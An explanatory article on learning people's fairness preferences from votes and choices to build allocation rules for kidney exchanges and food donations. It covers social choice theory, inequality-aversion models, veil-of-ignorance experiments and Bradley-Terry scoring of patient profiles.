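# Learning Fairness Preferences from Votes to Allocate Resources with AI

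## What does it mean to allocate resources by fairness views learned from votes?

Some computer systems help decide who receives a scarce resource, such as a donated kidney, a delivery of surplus food or a share of a common fund. Each system needs an allocation rule, a procedure that determines who receives what in every case that may come up. Usually experts or managers write the rule. In kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, a committee often sets the priority weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) calls the results opaque and ad hoc. The alternative is to ask many people to make choices, estimate from those choices what each person considers fair, and build the rule from the estimates.

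Researchers hope to estimate a person's fairness preference, meaning their view of how people ought to share a resource, as distinct from what they want to receive themselves. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this distinction when he separated people's "tastes" in their own consumption from their socially directed "values", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. A ballot does not show whether the voter's tastes or values produced it.

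Freedman and colleagues give three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. Some decisions must be made too quickly to consult anybody, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. Others, such as those about a single online advertisement, are too trivial to bother a person with, though the moral effect of all advertisements together may be large. Still others involve calculations too difficult for people. In allocation, the main difficulties are volume and calculation. At 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops to charities, each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day, according to *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). That is too many to hold a vote on each one before the food spoils. In a kidney exchange, finding the best set of swaps is "NP-hard" once a swap may involve three or more donor-patient pairs, which means that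 no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Exchanges therefore rely on specialised optimisation software.

### The four steps

The method has four steps: collect votes or choices, estimate what each person considers fair, combine the estimates, and turn the result into an allocation rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) described an early version in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using self-driving car crashes as their test case. Procaccia (2026) teaches much the same steps in *Social Choice and AI*, a university lecture, with food donations as the example.

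Collecting choices usually means asking people to make pairwise comparisons, in which they choose between two options, such as two patients or two policies. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 per visitor. Even a dataset this large can underrepresent some people. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford University course slides, gives the example of a system that helps scientists review papers. If its designers mostly query the reviewers who write long, prompt reviews, they hear too little from junior staff and from people with children or parents to look after.

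A few dozen answers cover a tiny part of the cases a rule may meet, so researchers have to estimate the rest. They describe each candidate by features, such as a neighbourhood's poverty rate or the distance a driver must cover, and assume that a person weighs those features fairly consistently. Suppose a volunteer accepts up to five extra miles of driving for every ten extra percentage points of poverty. Her choices fit a simple formula, the poverty rate minus twice the distance in miles. A food pantry eight miles away, in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 30%, scores 30 − 16 = 14. Another, two miles away with a poverty rate of 15%, scores 15 − 4 = 11. The formula predicts that she would send the food to the farther pantry, even if nobody asked her about that pair.

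Her formula is a scoring rule, an allocation rule that computes a score for each candidate from weighted features and serves the highest-scoring candidates first. The list of weights, here 1 and −2, is its scoring vector. Real people contradict themselves, so researchers treat each choice as partly random and look for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Aggregation means combining many people's votes, rankings or scoring vectors into one collective decision or rule, and designers disagree about when to do it. Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and estimated a single set of weights, so that, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, no voting takes place. This method is simple, but its estimate is the same whether every participant is torn between two patients or two equal camps disagree about them. Noothigattu and colleagues instead fitted a model to each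 voter and then merged the models into a summary. Lee and colleagues kept each person's model separate. For each new food donation, their software ranks the possible recipients once for every participant and counts those rankings as ballots. In this last design, called virtual democracy, a learned model of each voter votes on that person's behalf in every new case.

To turn a collective view into a working rule, someone has to decide how much influence the view should have. At 412 Food Rescue, the software gives a human dispatcher a ranked list of recommendations. Noothigattu and colleagues would consult the learned preferences only after every technical way of avoiding a crash, and every legal constraint, had failed to settle the matter. In the kidney study, the learned weights only break ties between solutions that give equally many transplants. Freedman and colleagues thus placed the number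 of transplants above anything their participants might prefer without asking them, though that may well be the right order. Stanford University makes the general point that every technical choice in such systems is also a choice about whose preferences matter.

### Cases, policies and principles

People can vote on single cases, on whole policies that they have lived under, or on stated principles. The answers carry different information.

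A person who knows nothing about algorithms can judge a concrete case, such as a choice between two patients, in seconds. The weakness of relying on single cases is that some views of fairness concern the pattern of decisions rather than any one decision. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) identify proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment as priorities whose implications in one case can depend on what happens in others. For example, someone who thinks two charities should take turns cannot say which should get today's delivery without knowing which got yesterday's.

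A vote on a policy avoids this difficulty. For example, players of an investment game can try out two ways of redistributing a common fund and then vote for the one they prefer. By then they have experienced the consequences, including ones they would not have foreseen. But they are choosing between whole policies, so their votes give researchers little idea which parts of a policy won or lost their support.

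People can also vote on principles directly. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process for sharing out a fund in which participants jointly defined eight "impact fields" and weighted their importance before casting points for individual projects. Freedman and colleagues also began by asking people which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought to take into account. But Lee and colleagues observe that people who agree wholeheartedly on a high-level principle tend to disagree when it has to be turned into thresholds and trade-offs. For example, "give more to those in greater need" leaves open whether need means poverty, distance from the nearest grocer, or the number of people to feed. To address this, they had participants compare cases and also let them write down explicit weights. Participants later chose whichever of the two resulting models represented them better.

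### Five principles and a hundred meal boxes

Several fairness principles come up often. Under equal shares, everyone gets the same amount. *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice* (Shah and Micha, 2024) gives a looser version for goods that people value differently: each of *n* people should value what they receive at least 1/*n* as much as they value everything together. Sharing by need gives more to those who lack more. The principle of greatest total benefit, or utilitarianism, maximizes the sum (or average) of everyone's benefit. Priority to the worst off, or egalitarian welfare, maximizes the benefit of the person who benefits least. Reward for contribution gives people shares in proportion to what they put in.

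Suppose a charity has 100 meal boxes, each enough for one person, to divide between two shelters. Shelter A houses 150 people and shelter B houses 50. For the last principle, suppose also that A's volunteers collected 60 of the boxes and B's collected 40.

| Principle | Boxes for A / B | Residents fed at A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the shelters | 50 / 50 | 33% / 100% |
| Need, measured by headcount | 75 / 25 | 50% / 50% |
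| Greatest total benefit | any split with at most 50 for B | 100 people in all |
| Priority to the worse-off shelter | 75 / 25 | 50% / 50% |
| Reward for contribution | 60 / 40 | 40% / 80% |

Total benefit can't help the charity choose among splits that use every box, since each feeds 100 people. Giving priority to the worst off does help, but only because the table compares shelters. If the charity compared individuals, the worst-off person would have no box under any split, since there are 200 people and only 100 boxes.

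The table also shows why it is difficult to infer principles from votes. Need and priority to the worst off both lead to a 75/25 split, so a vote for that split is no evidence for one over the other. A case in which a fifth of the boxes sent to A spoil on the way can separate them. Need by headcount still gives 75/25, which now feeds 40% of A and 50% of B. Priority to the worse-off shelter gives roughly 79/21, which feeds about 42% of each. Total benefit, which did not favour any split before, now favours 50/50 because boxes for B do not spoil. What researchers can learn about a voter's principles therefore depends heavily on which cases they ask about.

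There is little reason to expect voters to agree. Lee and colleagues recount earlier findings on how people want software to divide tasks. Some groups preferred a random draw that treated everyone equally, some wanted each person's wishes satisfied to a similar degree, and others wanted working time to count as well.

### Majority, average and Borda count

We now ignore spoilage and have five people vote on how to split the meal boxes. Three want the split by need, 75/25, and two want the equal split, 50/50. Under majority rule, an option wins if more than half of the voters choose it, so shelter A gets 75 boxes and shelter B gets 25. The charity could instead average the five proposals, which gives shelter A (3 × 75 + 2 × 50) / 5 = 65 boxes and shelter B 35. This split, which nobody voted for, feeds 43% of the people at A and 70% of those at B.

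Neither answer is neutral. Majority rule gives two of the five voters no influence on the outcome. Averaging moves the outcome towards them, but the resulting split follows no principle that any of the five holds. Voters can also shift the average by exaggerating. If one supporter of the equal split had written 25/75 instead, the average would have moved to 60/40, while the majority result would not have changed.

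The other basic voting rule is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. The option with the most points wins. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none. Suppose 65/35 is added to the ballot as a third option. The three supporters of need rank the options 75/25, 65/35, 50/50, and the other two voters rank them in reverse. The totals are 6 points for 75/25, 5 for 65/35 and 4 for 50/50, so 75/25 wins, which is also the majority's choice.

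The majority's first choice does not always win. Suppose the two minority voters now rank the compromise, 65/35, first, 50/50 second and 75/25 last. The compromise then wins with 7 points, against 6 for 75/25 and 2 for 50/50, even though three of the five voters put 75/25 first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes a similar conflict with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats every rival head to head, but loses the Borda count by 38 points to 44 to the closest rival, whom they beat by 11 votes to 10. Theorists have disagreed since the 18th century about who should win such elections.

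### The roots in social choice theory

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in 18th-century France, and credits its growth in the 20th century to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Condorcet found that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

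Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority rule. No procedure for turning individual rankings of more than two options into a collective ranking can do all of the following: handle any rankings people submit; always produce a ranking rather than a circle; place one option above another whenever everyone does; avoid letting one person's preferences always decide the result; and order any two options solely by how people rank those two. Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce Condorcet's circles. The Borda count fails the last. In the meal box example, removing 50/50, which no voter put first, from the final ballot above changes the winner from 65/35 to 75/25.

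Some political theorists conclude that the "will of the people" is an illusion. Others, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, reply that nobody can reasonably demand all of Arrow's conditions at once. A designer of allocation rules has to give up one of the conditions, and it is better to know which. Arrow's procedures also use only rankings, whereas learned models produce numbers. Numbers can be combined in more ways, such as averaging, but only if one voter's numbers mean the same as another's. Arrow doubted that this could ever hold for the strength of people's preferences. It does hold for numbers of meal boxes, which mean the same thing whoever proposes them. The weights in a scoring vector are harder to compare, because in the usual models a person who answers consistently ends up with larger weights than one who wavers. A plain average would therefore give the more consistent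 person more say.

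## Do votes show what people think is fair or what benefits them?

Every method of combining people's views assumes that researchers know those views, but they only have votes. A vote for equal shares may come from somebody who thinks equal shares are fair, or from somebody who would get more that way. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both explanations fit the same data, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right. A model trained on a million votes from people who would all gain from equal shares may predict similar votes very well, but its designers still won't know why people voted that way. This matters when they apply the model to people who would lose from equal shares, or tell the public that the rule is fair.

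### What a single vote can show

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for a person who cares about both money and inequality. For two people it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the person's own payoff, y is the other person's, and U is how good the person finds the outcome. The number α (alpha) is the penalty for each dollar by which the person falls behind, and β (beta) is the penalty for each dollar by which they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β below 1, because somebody with a β of 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away merely to shrink their lead. Their benchmark is an equal split, which is reasonable in a laboratory where participants arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. It is less obviously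 right for two patients, one of whom has waited six years longer.

Suppose a poor player holds 2 and a rich player holds 8, and each votes on whether both should have 5 instead. The poor player values the unequal split at 2 − 6α and the equal split at 5, so they prefer the equal split for any α ≥ 0. A poor player who cares only about money therefore votes the same way as one who hates inequality, and the vote doesn't show which motive a poor player had.

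The rich player rates (8, 2) at 8 − 6β and (5, 5) at 5, and so votes to give up 3 only if β is above 0.5. That vote is informative because a purely selfish player would vote the other way. A refusal shows only that β is below 0.5. A player with a β of 0.4 would also refuse, but dislikes being ahead enough to trade (8, 2) for (6, 6). Researchers can therefore narrow β down by varying how much the rich player must give up for equality. They can narrow α down by offering the poor player an equal split that gives both players less, such as (1, 1) in place of (2, 8), which appeals only to somebody with an α above 1/6. But α measures a dislike of being behind, which Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) interpret as envy in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, and envy is an odd basis for a public allocation rule.

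Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The averages were about 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β, so a rich player with the average β would keep the 8. But people vary widely. To match earlier bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25, and 40% have 0.6.

In a group of 100 voters who fit that distribution, half poor and half rich, all 50 poor voters and 20 of the rich choose (5, 5), so equality gets 70 votes. Yet only 40 of the 100 would vote for it if they were all in the rich player's position. If 80 of the voters were poor and the distribution stayed the same, equality would get 88 votes. A designer who read the tallies as fairness preferences would conclude that the public had become much more egalitarian, even though nobody's idea of fairness had changed.

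The difficulty also arises in practice. In the investment game mentioned earlier, players' votes tracked their payouts relative to other players'. But there is evidence that not every vote is selfish. Fehr and Charness (2024) review the experimental evidence and conclude that only a minority of people are purely self-interested. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *What do people value in equality?* that as inequality has grown, demand for redistribution has stagnated, even among the poorest people, who would presumably gain most from it.

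Designers can try to separate views about fairness from self-interest by asking people who have no stake in the outcome, asking people who do not yet know their stake, or keeping the same voters and modelling their self-interest.

### Asking people with no stake

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to act as a hotel manager who must pick one drink for two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and chose. In one of the 20 tables they worked through, every drink was the best choice under a different principle:

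| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Small gap between guests |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | The worse-off guest |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | Greatest total |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | Greatest single enjoyment |

In four other tables, all the drinks had the same total, so a preference for the greatest total could not explain the choice. In four more, every drink left the worse-off guest equally happy, which ruled out priority to the worst off as an explanation. Gates and colleagues then scored every drink on all four principles and found the weights on those scores that made each participant's choices most probable. Among the 36 participants in the basic version, the largest weight fell on priority to the worst off for 83% and on the greatest total for 3%. Average weights from half the participants, fitted on half the tables, predicted 73% of the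 other participants' choices on the remaining tables, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Priority to the worst off also came first when a robot served the guests, though for a smaller majority (63%). In a second experiment, participants served the same guests two or three times. Priority to the worst off fitted their choices best when the researchers added up what each guest received across all rounds, so participants seem to have let a guest do badly in one round and made up for it in the next.

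This approach assumes that people without a stake take the question seriously, but they might answer carelessly or try to look good when their answers have no consequences. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested this by comparing a hypothetical survey with choices that could set a real person's monthly earnings, anywhere from $500 to $5,700. The results were nearly identical, and people's views stayed stable over time. This supports the use of hypothetical surveys, which is helpful because designers can rarely let respondents decide real cases.

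A harder problem is how much outsiders know about the people affected. Gates and colleagues gave participants an exact number for each guest's enjoyment, which nobody can do for two kidney patients. They also deliberately left out need and merit, so their result concerns guests who are equally needy and equally deserving.

It can also be hard to find people with no stake in the outcome. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, recruited lay people, whereas earlier interview studies had asked patients or medical professionals. Some of the lay participants still had personal experience of kidney problems, and any of the others might one day need a transplant.

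### Asking people who do not know their position

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* summarises the idea, they do not know their own status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or even psychological make-up. They therefore cannot tilt the rules in their own favour. Rawls concluded that they would protect the worst-off, since any of them might end up in that position. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would instead choose whatever gives the highest average benefit. They disagreed largely about probability. Harsanyi gave each person an equal chance of landing in every position, while Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign probabilities to the positions.

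Rawls's reasoning favours payoffs of (5, 5) over (8, 3) because the worse-off person gets 5 instead of 3. If the numbers measure benefit, Harsanyi's reasoning favours (8, 3) because its average is 5.5 instead of 5. But if they are dollars, and each doubling of a person's money does that person the same amount of good, Harsanyi's reasoning compares the products of the payoffs and favours (5, 5), by 25 to 24. A wholly selfish voter with an even chance of getting either person's payoff would make the same calculation. The veil hides which option would benefit the voter, but a vote for (5, 5) from behind it may come from concern for whoever gets 3 or from fear of being that person, so fairness is hard to tell apart from caution.

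In an experiment described in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students choose among four principles for distributing income: the highest income for the worst off, the highest average income, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a cap on inequality. A random draw with known odds then placed each student in one of five income classes, and the experimenters paid them a dollar for every $10,000 of income. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's work found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, a compromise that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi predicted.

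Weidinger and colleagues offered no such compromise in their own experiments. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies of a tree-harvesting game. Each participant had one of four fields, some much richer than others, and was promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest. In most of the studies, participants believed that three other people held the remaining fields, but these players were bots. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the players in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the richest. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others did not.

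Behind the veil, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high as without it in the first study. In two larger studies that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The smaller figures are more reliable, because the first study had 209 people and its estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

Participants then drew a new field and said what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst off drew a field that put them at a disadvantage under that principle. Among them, 66% of those in the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. The veil had no similar effect on the other principle, which 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept when it would have put them at a disadvantage.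 The result is encouraging, but because the extra round was hypothetical, nobody lost money by keeping a principle.

It is less clear whether fairness or caution drove these choices. Weidinger and colleagues argue that it was fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining themselves accounted for about 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for under 7%. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and those who had just chosen to help the disadvantaged had an obvious reason to call their choice fair.

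Two smaller studies complicate this result. In one, participants knew that the other players were bots, and the veil still had an effect, though it was barely statistically significant. Concern for real people therefore can't fully explain the effect. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only the charts, and found no significant effect. With 196 people analysed, they could have missed a modest one. The words "most disadvantaged" may also have contributed to the effect when the descriptions were shown.

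Other experiments give conflicting evidence about the motive. *In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a 2016 laboratory study, found that people's preferences for redistribution became more extreme as they grew surer of their income. It concludes that most people want redistribution out of financial self-interest, which behind a veil amounts to buying insurance. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) tests the motive more directly. Participants chose a distribution of wealth for a group and an investment portfolio for themselves, with the same odds for their own wealth in both. Only the first choice affected anyone else, so a difference between the two suggests concern for how others fare. Participants fell into distinct social types, which were unrelated to their attitudes to risk. This is stronger evidence than people's own accounts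 of their choices that decisions behind a veil can reflect more than caution, though it does not show that everyone behind a veil is impartial.

Gates and colleagues also tried a veil, telling 33 participants that they were one of the two guests without saying which. Priority to the worst off was the best fit for 16 of them (48%), compared with about 30 of 36 participants in the basic version. Some of those behind the veil described the choice as a gamble. Gates and colleagues report no significant difference between their five versions of the task, but they compared total scores on the four principles, not the number of participants each principle fitted best. Chance would produce so large a gap in that number well under one time in a hundred, although this comparison picks out the most unusual of the five groups after seeing the results.

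These results are compatible with those of Weidinger and colleagues, who compared people behind the veil with people who knew their position. Together, the two studies suggest that people behind a veil care more about the worst off than interested parties do, but less than outsiders do. This ordering is tentative because the tasks were very different.

A veil of ignorance also works only if people treat their own position as unknown. Baumann and Liu (2026), in *Overconfidence behind the veil of ignorance*, have registered an experiment on how people judge their chances of reaching the top before they decide how to share income. Someone who expects to end up rich votes as a rich person would. Outside the laboratory, most people already know a lot about their position, and a hospital patient who is asked to imagine not knowing her blood type still knows it.

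### Modelling self-interest

The remaining option is to let people vote from their own positions and estimate how far their own gain influenced them. If the same person votes sometimes as the poor player and sometimes as the rich one, with different trade-offs between the players' payoffs, a researcher can estimate that person's α and β. The researcher must know what every voter stands to gain and assume that a voter's attitude to inequality stays the same when their position changes. Some votes must also be between a more equal option and one that benefits the voter more. If all the votes come from poor players, the more equal option is always the one that benefits the voter, and no statistical technique can separate the two motives.

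Nunnari and Pozzi's figures give reasons to doubt that these attitudes are stable. Estimates of α are higher in games where players respond to each other than in tasks where one person decides alone, while estimates of β are lower. About 40% of the α estimates are zero or negative, whereas Fehr and Schmidt ruled out negative values and assumed that 70% of people have an α above zero. α and β also show no clear correlation, so a researcher who knows how much a poor voter dislikes being behind can predict little about how that voter would act if they were ahead.

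More fundamentally, Fehr and Schmidt's formula is a poor match for allocation because it covers only inequality between the voter and other people, while an allocation rule mostly divides resources among other people. With three people, the formula averages the voter's comparisons with the other two. A voter who gets nothing while two others share 10 is 10 behind in total whether they split it 5 and 5 or 8 and 2, so under the formula the voter does not care which split they choose. A designer would need to add and estimate another term for how the voter wants others to fare.

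Self-interest can also shape what people sincerely believe is fair. Gates and colleagues cite several experiments in which a personal stake biased people's interpretation of fairness. A model that subtracts the voter's gain would not remove this bias.

Voters who know that an AI will learn from their votes may have another motive. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who believed that their answers would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this lost them money, and continued to do so after the researchers told them that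 the training had ended.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three further experiments in which some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They could have profited by teaching it to accept anything, but they still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to intuition. Whatever the cause, a model that explained these answers by the money at stake would get them wrong. The rejections also don't establish that participants held an impartial view of fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who turns down 1 dollar out of 10 has an α (aversion to getting less than others) above 1/8, but their β (aversion to getting more than others) could be anything the model allows.

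### The case for interested votes

One reply is that designers should stop trying to remove self-interest, because people with a stake know things that outsiders do not. The manager of a food pantry knows that its freezer has broken, and a dialysis patient knows what another year of waiting is like. The philosophy textbook chapter *Unit 5* grants a related criticism of Rawls, that his veil of ignorance leads people to ignore too much of the real world, but defends the veil because people's own concerns can bias their thinking about justice.

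If the votes of people with a stake in the outcome mainly reflected their knowledge of needs, those people should keep their principles when they change places and the facts stay the same. Weidinger and colleagues' second study allows a rough check. Among participants who had known their field from the start and whose principle later put them at a disadvantage, only about a third kept it, whichever of the two principles they had chosen, even though they had learned nothing new about anybody's needs. However, the game gave nobody private knowledge, so it can't show how much knowledge real stakeholders would add.

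Counting self-interested votes does not reliably serve the voters' interests either. Suppose a rule change benefits 60 people by 1 each and harms 40 others by 3 each. If everyone votes for their own advantage, the change passes by 60 to 40, even though the total gain is 60 and the total loss is 120. The count also leaves out people who are too ill to vote or who will only need the resource next year.

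The reply is much stronger as an argument for asking stakeholders about facts. If the manager of the pantry with the broken freezer votes to send a delivery elsewhere, a model may learn that she cares little about her own clients. If she reports the broken freezer, somebody can check it, and the rule can account for it at every pantry in the same situation. Affected people may have a right to vote whatever their motives, but that argument concerns legitimacy and gives a designer no reason to read their votes as judgements of fairness.

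## How do choices between patients become priority weights for kidneys?

Freedman and colleagues' kidney study covers the whole process, from surveying people about their choices to building a working program that uses those choices to allocate kidneys. The researchers recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The respondents were outsiders with no kidney of their own at stake.

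### How a kidney exchange works

A typical pair in a kidney exchange is a patient and a willing donor whose blood type or tissue is incompatible with the patient's. South Korea started the first exchange programme in 1991 and the Netherlands started the first national one in 2003, according to van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues (2026) in *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs*. They list 27 countries with national programmes. A single matching run succeeds for about 30% of participants in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands and about 46% in the United States, so many pairs go through several runs.

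In a cycle, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. Hospitals usually do all of a cycle's operations at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore allow only short cycles, typically of no more than two, three or four pairs. A volunteer donor without a patient of their own can also start a chain, which the software handles in much the same way.

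The software lists every allowed cycle and chain and gives each one a variable, x, which is 1 if the exchange goes ahead and 0 if it does not. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

maximise the sum of w_c · x_c over all cycles and chains c,
with each pair in at most one c for which x_c = 1

Here w_c is the total weight of the transplants in c. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the program maximizes the number of transplants.

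Several solutions can tie for that number. Suppose the patients in pairs 1 and 3 have blood type B and their donors have type A, while the patient in pair 2 has type A and the donor has type B. Pair 2 can trade with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, because its donor gives only one kidney. Either way, two patients get a kidney and one keeps waiting. Without further instructions, which patient keeps waiting depends on some detail of how the solver works. Freedman and colleagues wanted it to depend on people's moral judgements instead.

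### Which attributes may count

The researchers first asked 100 respondents to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each respondent named four patient attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded attributes that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility. They kept only the categories that more respondents wanted the policy to consider than to ignore.

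Respondents named age 80 times as a factor that should count and 10 times as one that should not. Behavioural health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions for and 5 against. General health problems unrelated to the kidneys, such as cancer, had 44 for and 9 against. The researchers used only these three factors. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against. Most respondents did not accept race as a reason for priority. Leaving race out of the patient descriptions keeps a model from learning to use it directly, but Freedman and colleagues warn that subtler biases can remain.

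An open question like this shows what comes to mind, which isn't quite what people would accept. Only nine respondents suggested considering criminal records, but the researchers point out that many more might have agreed if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably led more respondents to mention it.

Patients may consider different attributes important than the online respondents did. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* (Tong, Jan and colleagues, 2012), 37 Australians who were on dialysis or had received a transplant discussed allocation criteria in groups and then ranked them. Tissue matching came first, followed by waiting time and medical urgency. Lifestyle factors such as smoking and drinking came 12th out of 23, slightly below family circumstances, whereas the online respondents had mentioned behavioural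 health about three times as often as dependents. The Australian patients cared about conduct, but many of their misgivings were about people who had lost an earlier transplant by not following their treatment, which is different from drinking before diagnosis. The two studies used different methods, and 37 people is a small group, so this is only a hint that the choice of respondents affects which attributes enter the model.

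### From 8,092 choices to eight scores

For the second survey, Freedman and colleagues gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new respondents chose which of the two fictional patients in every pair should get a single kidney, which produced 8,092 choices. The pairs came in random order, and half of the respondents saw the two patients in reversed positions on the screen.

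| Patient | Chosen | Direct score | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
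| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which belongs to a family called random utility models. In these models, a person faced with two options attaches a value to each and picks the one with the higher value. The value has a fixed part, which the researcher wants to estimate, and a random part, which changes from one choice to the next. The random part stands for everything the model leaves out, including careless slips and, when researchers pool many people's answers, differences of opinion. If the random parts follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing option i over option j is

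P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

where p_i, the score of option i, is the exponential of its fixed part. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes nothing, so the researchers set the top score to 1. The second profile's score of 0.236 then means that respondents choose the first profile over it with a probability of 1 / 1.236, or about 81%.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with 100 imaginary people who compare three patients. Of these, 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. The scores that make these choices most probable are 1.00 for *a*, 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The model can't match all three figures because it has only two free numbers, the scores of *b* and *c* relative to *a*. It also assumes that odds multiply. The odds are 1.70 to 1 for *a* over *b* and 1.38 to 1 for *b* over *c*, so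 they should be 2.35 to 1 for *a* over *c*, but they are actually 2.57 to 1. A gap this size could easily be chance, but a large one would suggest that no single score per patient can explain the answers.

The researchers estimated the scores in two ways. The direct method estimates a separate score for each profile, without using its attributes. The attribute-based method estimates one weight per attribute and adds the weights to get the logarithm of the score, so each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor: about 0.29 for skin cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70. A 70-year-old who drinks heavily but has no skin cancer therefore scores 0.13 × 0.09, or about 0.012. This is the same kind of scoring rule as the one for the food pantries, with three patient attributes in place of poverty and distance.

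The paper's attribute-based scores don't match the profiles printed beside them. A 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer is given 0.089, but the factors for heavy drinking and cancer multiply to 0.038, the score printed for the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. The scores fit exactly if they are assigned in order of the profiles' ID numbers instead of the table's rows, so this is probably a typesetting error. The table above assigns them by ID number, and both methods then rank the eight profiles in the same order.

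The direct method can capture effects of combined attributes that the other method misses. Among 30-year-olds, heavy drinking alone lowers the direct score to 0.103 and cancer alone lowers it to 0.236. If the two effects simply multiplied, a patient with both would score 0.024. The actual score is 0.036, so each drawback seems to matter somewhat less when the patient already has the other. But the direct method can't score a profile that nobody compared. Ten two-valued attributes would produce 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs, leaving a designer little choice but to score the attributes instead. Freedman and colleagues had only eight profiles and used the direct scores in their simulations.

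### Breaking ties with the scores

The adapted program solves the matching problem twice. The first time, it gives every transplant a weight of 1 to find the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second time, it maximises the total score of the patients who receive a kidney, while requiring that at least Q patients receive one.

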